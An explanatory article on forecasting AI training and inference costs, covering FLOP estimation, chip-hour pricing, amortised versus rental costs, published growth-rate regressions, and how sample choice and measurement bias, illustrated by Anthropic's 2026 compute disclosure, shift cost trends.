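# Forecasting AI Training and Inference Costs from Historical Regressions

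## What an AI cost forecast contains

An AI cost forecast is an estimate of what it will cost to train or run AI models at some future date. Forecasters usually start with records of past models (how much computation each one took, what the hardware cost, how much the developer spent), fit a growth curve to those records, and extend the curve. The fitting uses ordinary statistics, but defining "cost" is harder because the word covers several quantities that differ by factors of ten or more and do not all move in the same direction.

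Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its staff and colleagues at Stanford wrote *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), one of the main regressions of training cost. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the training compute thresholds that trigger legal duties. Regulators can use such forecasts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that they use these thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, and update them as the technology changes. Developers also commit money based on their own forecasts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating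 loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

### Training, inference and FLOP

Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training for language models, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as science problems or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or do work. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it.

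The unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. Developers often keep that total to themselves, but an outsider who knows the number of parameters and the amount of training text can approximate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, gives the reasoning. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working back through the model, to find how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. So:

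training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. By this rule, a model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs about 10^26 FLOP. By comparison, Epoch AI lists AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at 3.1 × 10^23.

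### From FLOP to dollars

Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision that developers often use in training. The peak is higher at lower precision, so a forecaster has to use the peak speed for the precision of the run.

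Real workloads fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the fraction they achieve. Epoch AI's methods page puts it at 30 to 50% for large training runs. With utilisation in hand, the cost of a run follows from an identity:

cost = training compute / (peak chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

The division gives chip-seconds, which the forecaster divides by 3,600 to get chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this formula to price the models of two Chinese companies.

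A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use ten times the compute at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and the developer achieves 40% utilisation, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would then take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

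Every input affects that answer in proportion. At 30% utilisation the same run costs $185 million, and at 50% it costs $111 million. Reinforcement learning can raise the cost much more, because the model spends much of that stage generating its own attempts, and chips generate text less efficiently than they process a fixed training set. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If utilisation were 10% for the whole run in the example, it would cost $556 million for the same number of FLOPs.

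The price per chip-hour is also unsettled. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour when Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024. By mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those prices, the $139 million run would cost $190 million or $245 million, respectively.

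A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so the forecaster has to choose what an hour of chip time is worth. One option is the amortised cost, which is the share of the purchase price that the run uses up, usually with energy added. Cottier and colleagues put it at $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Buying the hardware for that run outright would have cost about $800 million, or twenty times as much. Both are reasonable answers to what GPT-4 cost, but they suit different purposes: the amortised figure for studying the economics of training, and the purchase price for judging who can afford to enter the field.

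### One run, a year's bill and a customer's price

The identity gives the cost of only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers experiment at smaller scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. The yearly compute bill includes all of this, along with inference.

Using press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs accounted for roughly $500 million, a tenth of the research and development figure. Denain and Wu made the same calculation from the stock-market filings of two smaller companies, and found that final runs took 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Three companies make a small sample, and the estimates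 have wide error bars, but treating the total cost of a developer's released models as its research budget will probably give a figure four to ten times too low.

The split between research and inference also shifts from year to year. At OpenAI, research took the larger share in 2024, but the two were about even in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

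What a customer pays is a different number again. Developers sell access by subscription or by the million tokens, and the price has to cover inference plus whatever margin the market allows. The cost side follows from the same identity, with 2 FLOP per parameter per token in place of 6, because inference needs only the forward pass. Processing a million tokens with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP. On the chip from the example, at an assumed 10% utilisation and $2 an hour, that is a little over half a chip-hour, or $1.11. (The sketch leaves out the extra work that long inputs require.)

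The developer need not charge $1.11. For 2025, Epoch AI used reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%, which implies $2.7 billion of inference costs, or 60 cents for each dollar that customers paid. A developer can cut prices without lowering its costs by accepting a smaller margin, or keep prices the same as its costs fall. So although published price lists are convenient data for a regression on inference, they measure cost only indirectly.

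### Growth factors and doubling times

Quantities in AI tend to grow by multiplication, so forecasters describe them with a growth factor: the number by which the quantity multiplies each year. If a cost starts at C and has a growth factor g, then after t years it is C × g^t. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(cost) = log(C) + t × log(g)

which is the equation of a straight line with slope log(g). This is why charts of AI costs nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up means multiplication by the same amount. Constant percentage growth, an ever-steeper curve on ordinary graph paper, becomes a line that a forecaster can fit with a ruler or a standard regression. A bend in the line means that the growth factor itself has changed.

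Some authors express the annual growth factor g as a doubling time or as a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log(2) / log(g), and the number of orders of magnitude per year is the base-10 logarithm of g.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125 |
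| 3.5x | 6.6 months | 0.54 | 43 |
| 2.4x | 9.5 months | 0.38 | 14 |
| 1.49x | 20.9 months | 0.17 | 3.3 |

All four rates come from published estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026, lists growth rates of 5x for the training compute of frontier language models, 3.5x for training costs and 1.49x for computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips. The 2.4x is the older estimate of cost growth by Cottier and colleagues. The last column shows that if two forecasters start from the same model but one uses 2.4x and the other 3.5x, their cost forecasts will differ by a factor of three after three years.

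Growth factors combine in the same way as the quantities they describe. Cost is compute divided by compute per dollar, so the growth factor of cost should be about 5 / 1.49, or 3.4, if utilisation holds steady. This is close to the dashboard's 3.5x, though the check is rough because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. If a forecaster's three growth rates are badly inconsistent, the forecaster has probably mixed definitions. A falling price has a growth factor below one. "Ten times cheaper every year" means g = 0.1, and the formula, with its sign reversed, gives a halving time of 3.6 months.

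### What rises and what falls

People who argue about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different costs. The cost of the newest frontier model (one among the largest of its day by training compute) has risen for a decade because developers have increased the computation used for each generation faster than chips have improved.

The cost of matching a fixed level of performance falls. Better chips lower the price of each FLOP, and better training methods reduce the number of FLOP needed for a given result, which is called an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. If, for illustration, a year of research cut the computation needed to match the $139 million model by two-thirds, and each dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing, a competitor could match that model for about $31 million. In the same year, at 3.5x growth, the cost of a new frontier model would rise to $486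 million. Both forecasts are correct and start from the same training run, but after one year they differ by a factor of nearly sixteen.

Holding performance fixed is difficult because most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare models, become too easy within months or years of their release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) statistically combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. Any forecast of falling cost depends on a choice of performance measure, and a different measure can give a different rate of decline.

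Total spending is price times quantity, so it follows neither of these trends directly. If the price of a million tokens drops to a tenth while customers use thirty times as many, spending triples. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an industry in which unit costs are falling fast and usage is growing faster. It calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill at $433 million for the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

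Some of that increase reflects higher prices. In the same quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which the company, quoted by Rijo, called significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The slope of a regression on spending combines such price changes with growth in use, and the two can't be separated from the slope alone. Price trends also depend on the unit, since rent per chip-hour can rise while the price per token falls if each chip-hour yields enough additional tokens.

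## Measuring what past models cost to train

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so most cost figures are estimates. Researchers find out what hardware the developer used and for how long, price it, and fill the gaps with assumptions. Cottier and colleagues published one of the most detailed sets of these estimates. They started with a database of 796 notable models, of which 276 had a compute estimate and were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From those they selected every model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, which left 41. They excluded fine-tuned versions of models already on the list, because fine-tuning adds only a little training to an existing model and including both would count the original run twice. To price the hardware, they collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental rates covering 24 types of chip.

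### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Cottier and colleagues prefer to measure the amortised cost of the final run, which they calculate starting from the price of the hardware. A GPU installed in a cluster costs about twice as much as the bare chip, so they multiply the chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network that links the servers. Google has never sold its TPUs, so there is no price to look up. For each TPU generation, the researchers made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. Their estimates for the TPU v4 were $2,203 and $12,119, and they used the geometric mean, about $5,200.

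Next comes depreciation. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, so the researchers set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which GPU price-performance had been improving. A chip then keeps 72% of its value after one year. Two formulas turn this into a cost:

value at start of training = installed cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since purchase)

amortised cost = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

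A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln(10), the yearly rate at which the chip loses value when training starts. The second formula is a linear approximation, so for a year-long run it gives a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%. This error is small compared with the others. If the developer has not published the chip-hours, the researchers estimate them by dividing training compute by the speed the chips achieved.

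The last item is energy cost, which is the product of chip-hours, the hardware's rated power, the fraction of that power it actually draws (75% for GPUs, 43% for TPUs), an overhead factor for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity.

BLOOM, a language model that an open research collaboration trained in 2022, is a useful worked example because its developers reported the training time, 1,161,261 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 installed. By the time training began, about 1.6 years of depreciation had reduced that to $18,300, and each chip-hour of training used up 67 cents of value. Electricity adds about 6 cents per chip-hour, if each chip and its share of the server have a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts and a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents. At 73 cents per chip-hour, the run cost about $850,000. Cottier and colleagues estimated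 $0.8 million.

BLOOM probably cost more to train than estimated. Its grant was €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. The researchers could check only one other model, Meta's OPT-175B. Its training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while the amortised estimate was $0.7 million. Both estimates are too low, but two small models are too few to justify correcting the other 39. The researchers' simulation of the errors gives a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. For GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, the range is $12 million to $160 million.

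On average, chips made up 44% of the amortised cost, other server components 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. The method omits the data-centre building, its staff and maintenance, interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware, and the cost of acquiring training data.

### Rental prices and whole projects

A simpler approach is to multiply chip-hours by a cloud provider's rental rate. Cottier and colleagues matched each developer with its likely provider (Google Cloud for Google's laboratories, Microsoft Azure for OpenAI) and used the rate for a three-year commitment, because providers' quotes were well below their public prices. These estimates averaged about twice the amortised costs. Large developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements, so public rates overstate what they pay. But the two methods gave nearly the same growth rate, so a forecaster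 who needs only that rate can use the simpler method.

For four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), the researchers also estimated the full development cost, including experiments, failed runs and staff. To account for experiments and failed runs, they multiplied the final run's compute by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this factor is limited but comes from several models. Smaller versions of GPT-3 account for at least 14% of its compute, smaller versions of BLOOM account for about 63%, and OPT-175B's developers put their total at roughly twice the largest run. To estimate staff costs, the researchers counted the contributors named in each model's paper, assumed most worked on it part-time, and multiplied by a median pay package of $330,000 a year.

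Staff made up 29–49% of development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Much of the staff cost is equity, which is hard to value; without it, the staff share falls to 19–33%. The cost shares also depend on how papers credit contributors. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, but its paper lists 941 contributors against 284 for GPT-4, and the researchers suspect that they overcounted. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 45 models and put the hardware share at a similar 47–67%.

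Three other estimates for GPT-4 lie between the amortised cost of its final run and the purchase price of its hardware:

| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run, at cloud rental prices | $78 million |
| All development runs, amortised hardware | $90 million |
| All development runs, with energy and staff | about $140–190 million |
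| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

The rental figure is Epoch AI's estimate, published in Stanford University's AI Index for 2024. The range for full development is $90 million divided by the hardware share of 47–64%.

The definition of cost can also change which model looks more expensive. Gemini Ultra's amortised cost is $30 million, which is less than GPT-4's. At rental prices, the AI Index put Gemini Ultra at $191 million, well over twice the cost of GPT-4. Google trained Gemini on its own TPUs, which the amortised method values near what they cost Google to produce, while the rental method uses the price an outside customer would pay. A data set that mixed the two methods would contain jumps unrelated to the models.

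### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million run

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually complete account of one training run in the technical report for its language model DeepSeek-V3. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which puts the cost at $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the training that followed took only 5,000.

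DeepSeek stated that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and treats the chips as rented. Buying the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster would have cost $82 million, at an illustrative $40,000 each including servers and networking. If the multiplier that Cottier and colleagues used for experiments also applied to DeepSeek, computing for the whole project would have cost between $6.7 million and $22 million.

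In January 2025 many commentators compared the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's training run with the total budgets of American companies, which also cover years of research, staff and construction. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 is $78 million at rental prices. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a fourteenth as much, so its run was cheap, but by much less than the headlines implied.

### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

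DeepSeek disclosed enough to calculate directly what the run cost. For most recent frontier models, researchers have to estimate training compute, which they can do in several ways, before they can estimate cost.

Analysts can count the operations used in training if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If analysts know the hardware instead, they can multiply chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI did this for an OpenAI image model. OpenAI had said only that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation usually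 has to be guessed.

DeepSeek-V3 allows a comparison of the two methods. Its pretraining hours match the operation count if the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, which is within the usual range. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chips' peak speed. Applying a standard 40% utilisation to the 8-bit peak would give 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the true count.

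When neither a model's size nor its hardware is public, researchers can estimate its training compute from its performance. Epoch AI fits a curve of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. This works only if the undisclosed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models on the curve. If its developer has better methods, the estimate will be too high. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore fitted the curve only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

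Reinforcement learning makes it harder to infer pretraining compute from capability scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The companies measure loss on different texts and the test conditions varied, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, a researcher who estimated pretraining compute from those scores would infer growth across the three Sonnet models, even though their pretraining losses hardly differed.

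Prices offer another route. A forecaster takes the price per million tokens, subtracts an assumed profit margin, and divides the remaining cost by the cost of a chip-hour to find how much chip time a token takes. An assumed utilisation turns that time into FLOP, and 2 FLOP per parameter gives the number of active parameters. The amount of training text is still missing, so the forecaster assumes a ratio of tokens to parameters, usually one that would make the best use of a fixed compute budget. The result is:

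training compute = 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (active parameters)²

The formula squares the number of parameters, so overestimating a model's size by 44% about doubles the compute estimate.

Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how far off they could be. It expects a "Confident" entry to be right within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. GPT-4's entry is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. Cottier and colleagues allow for only a factor of 3 in chip-hours in their simulation, so their range of $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 may be too narrow.

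### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Kaplan disclosed in an article on pacing AI development that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and argued that the disclosure matters for regulation.

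Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, had made one of the estimates that now looked too high. Nesov had put the initial pretraining of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using assumptions about serving costs and profit margins among other things. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread about the disclosure, Nesov worked out which assumptions could have gone wrong:

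| Assumption | Earlier estimate | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation when serving customers | 0.6–0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training hardware, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The changes are consistent with each other. If the price and margin are right, the cost of serving a token is fixed. If the chips also achieve less of their peak speed than Nesov first assumed, that cost covers fewer operations per token, so the model must be smaller. With 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. With 450 billion and 60, it gives 7.3 × 10^25, which is about a quarter as much and below Anthropic's limit. The smaller model and the lower token ratio each roughly halve the total.

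The number format doesn't change the operation count, but it affects cost because each operation takes twice as much chip time in 16-bit as in 8-bit. Nesov's estimate of compute therefore fell by a factor of four, while the amount of hardware fell only by a factor of two. A cost regression that used the old estimate would have been wrong by a factor of two.

Other combinations would fit the disclosure just as well. Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models but no figure for any one of them, so outsiders can't tell which of Nesov's assumptions failed. Nesov infers that some Opus models, probably 4.5 to 4.8, fall below the limit, and thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceed it. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes training after pretraining, which widens the gap because the earlier estimate covered only pretraining.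 Nesov also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining the same model between releases. If so, several releases share one long run, and a database that counts a separate run for each will overstate the total.

The correction may not apply to other companies. According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If that is right, dividing every company's estimate by four would make the estimates for Anthropic's competitors too low.

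### How measurement errors change a trend

What such an error does to a forecast depends on how it changes over time. Let b be the factor by which an estimate exceeds the truth. On the logarithmic scale of a cost regression,

log(estimated cost) = log(true cost) + log(b)

If b is the same for every model, it raises the whole line without changing its slope. For example, if the true cost triples every year and the estimates are always four times too high, the fitted growth factor is still 3, but every forecast is four times too high. The forecaster therefore expects costs to reach each level about 15 months before they do.

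If b grows, the slope changes as well. Suppose estimates were accurate in 2023 and had drifted to four times too high by 2026. The bias then grows by a factor of 1.59 a year, and the forecaster measures an annual growth factor of 4.8 when the true factor is 3. A forecast extended to 2029 would be sixteen times too high. Purely random errors do less damage because they scatter the points around the line and make the slope less certain, but don't push it in a particular direction.

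Cottier and colleagues tested how much their assumptions affected the results. Setting depreciation at 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowered costs by 15% on average, and setting it at 0.18 raised them by 10%, but neither changed the growth rate significantly. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raised the growth rate from 2.4x to about 3x a year. One possible reason is that the researchers valued every generation of TPU at about $5,000, while Nvidia's prices rose from $5,699 for the P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. If Google's true costs rose too, the estimates for its later models are too low, which makes growth look slower. But leaving out the TPU models also removes most of Google's work from the sample, so the change could equally reflect a real difference between developers.

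The Anthropic disclosure affects data sets that run to 2026, but not the Cottier data, which end in 2023. The bias in the newer data sets may have grown over time. OpenAI published the size and training data of GPT-3 in 2020, so researchers could calculate its training compute. For recent frontier models, they often have to infer compute from performance or prices. If they calibrate on older, less efficient models, their estimates will increasingly overstate compute as algorithms improve. Selecting the ten largest models by estimated compute makes this worse, because a model is more likely to be selected if its compute is overestimated. Anthropic released no compute figures for its earlier models, so forecasters cannot yet tell how much of the measured growth is error.

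## Fitting and extending the training-cost trend

Given a list of models with release dates and estimated costs, forecasters usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost:

log C(t) = a + b t + error

C(t) is the cost of a model released at time t, with t in years. The line has intercept a and slope b, and the error is how far a particular model lies above or below it. With base-10 logarithms, the trend cost grows by a factor of 10^b each year.

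The standard way to choose a and b is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The resulting slope is

b = Σ (t − mean t) × (log C − mean log C) / Σ (t − mean t)²

The first bracket in the numerator is a model's distance from the middle of the period. A model released near the middle hardly affects the slope, even if its cost is far from the trend, while one released near either end can change the slope a lot. Because the regression uses the logarithm of cost, a $20,000 model that the trend predicts would cost $10,000 affects the slope as much as a $20 million model, released at the same time, that the trend predicts would cost $10 million.

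### The 2.4x trend

Cottier and colleagues fitted this equation to their sample of frontier models. They repeated it for other measures of cost:

| Cost measure | Models | Growth factor per year | 90% confidence interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x | 0.58 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x | 0.77 |
| Cloud rental prices | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x | 0.66 |

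R² is the share of the variation in log cost that the line accounts for. Here it is 0.58, so the linear trend in release date leaves 42% of the variation unexplained.

These figures come from the paper's 2025 revision. In the first version, Cottier and colleagues used 45 models and also estimated 2.4x, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. The revised interval is narrower only because it uses 90% confidence. At 95%, it would run from about 1.9x to 3.1x.

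To project the trend, the researchers started from GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data, at $40 million in March 2023. Growth of 2.4x a year takes that to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. (They noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a run of nearly that price as early as 2024.) The general formula for the wait until costs reach a target is

years = log(target cost / starting cost) / log(growth factor)

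For a target of $1 billion, this gives 3.7 years, or November 2026. Using the ends of the slope's 90% interval moves the date to March 2026 or November 2027. The starting cost matters more. GPT-4's 90% range was $12 million to $160 million, which at 2.4x annual growth puts the first billion-dollar run in spring 2028 or spring 2025, respectively. Starting from GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million and using the 2.5x annual growth rate for rental costs gives the end of 2025. According to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, the highest of Epoch AI's cost estimates was roughly ten times GPT-4's by July 2026.

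### What the growth factor does to a projection

Suppose a frontier run cost $100 million in 2024. The older estimate, the two ends of its interval and the 3.5x on Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 then lead to these costs:

| Growth factor | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0x | $200 million | $400 million | $0.8 billion |
| 2.4x | $240 million | $580 million | $1.4 billion |
| 2.9x | $290 million | $840 million | $2.4 billion |
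| 3.5x | $350 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |

After three years, the newer rate gives a cost well above the top of the older interval. Each estimate can still describe its own data accurately, because a confidence interval accounts for chance variation within the kind of models and period sampled, but not for the choice of which models and years to sample.

### Why the newer estimate is higher

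Epoch AI's dashboard gives no sample or interval for the 3.5x, so outsiders can't break down the difference exactly. But the compute trends behind the two cost figures are better documented, and they explain most of the difference.

The dashboard's 5x trend for training compute starts in 2020 and covers only language models that ranked in the top five by compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) used the same selection rule and found growth of 4.8x a year across 42 models, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x and an R² of 0.91. The Cottier sample starts in late 2015, covers the top ten, and includes game-playing and image models.

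To calculate depreciation, Cottier and colleagues used a rate of GPU improvement equal to 1.38x a year. Combined with cost growth of 2.4x a year, this implies that compute grew 3.3x a year. In a review of compute trends up to May 2024, Epoch AI found the same rate for top-ten models since 2018 when it included two early game-playing systems. Chips improved slightly faster in the newer data, by 1.49x a year, which alone would have slowed cost growth. The higher cost trend therefore comes from the higher compute trend, which depends on the models and years included.

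Epoch AI has also published the costs of individual models, which makes it possible to change one choice at a time. Epoch AI's table has 59 models released between September 2016 and July 2025, from research systems that cost a few thousand dollars to xAI's Grok 4 at $500 million. Least-squares fits to different parts of the table give:

| Models included | Number | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
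| All, 2016 to 2023 | 51 | 2.4x |
| All, 2016 to mid-2025 | 59 | 2.7x |
| All, 2020 to 2023 | 30 | 4.6x |
| All, 2020 to mid-2025 | 38 | 4.6x |
| Top-five language models, 2020 to mid-2025 | 28 | 3.9x |

Fitting the 51 models up to 2023 reproduces the 2.4x trend, although the sample is not identical to Cottier's. Adding the 2024 and 2025 models raises the growth factor only to 2.7x. The start date matters much more, since starting in 2020 instead of 2016, with the same end date, nearly doubles the growth factor. Restricting the sample to top-five language models then lowers it to 3.9x, because this removes several very cheap models from 2020 and 2021. The 90% interval for that last fit is about 3.1x to 4.9x, which includes the dashboard's 3.5x.

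So most of the change from 2.4x to 3.5x comes from dropping the years before 2020, when costs in the table grew by only about 1.8x a year, rather than from a sudden acceleration after 2023. Measurement error may also explain part of the newer slope, if estimates overstate recent models' compute by a growing margin.

A forecaster may well find both numbers on Epoch AI's site. In September 2025, its *Data on AI Models* still gave 2.4x for the largest models.

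### Which models count as frontier models

The word "frontier" can refer to quite different samples, and the growth rate changes with the sample. Epoch AI's review gives several rates for training compute:

| Models included | Period | Growth of compute per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
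| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Top ten, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top-ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, had more than 1,000 citations or had many users. Over three years, compute grows 36-fold at the lowest rate in the table and 857-fold at the highest.

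The 9.5x growth rate for notable language models is a poor guide to the future because it includes several years when developers were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Language models started out small and caught up around 2020, near the release of GPT-3. Growth then slowed to about 5x.

The rule a study uses to select frontier models can also affect the slope. Cottier and colleagues found similar growth rates whether they used the top three, five, ten or twenty models. Selecting models by their distance above the general compute trend gave a flatter slope, because it left out many of the earlier models. The researchers prefer a ranking because it depends only on whether the database contains the leading models, whereas rules based on percentiles or distance from a trend also shift when someone adds small models.

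A fixed threshold has a similar problem. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The few models that passed that mark in 2020 were exceptional for their time, but by 2024 many ordinary models passed it. A regression on such a sample compares leading models from earlier years with ordinary models from later ones, so it underestimates growth.

### Start dates and influential models

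A later start date excludes conditions that no longer hold, but it leaves fewer models to fit. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, which was too wide to distinguish slow growth from a more than tenfold increase every year.

An earlier cut-off for the data can matter just as much. Using only models released before June 2020, Epoch AI found that compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. After three years, projections based on those two rates differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x to summarize recent growth, partly because extending that range from GPT-3 comes close to the estimated compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. This is weaker evidence than a real forecast, since the researchers already knew those estimates when they chose the range.

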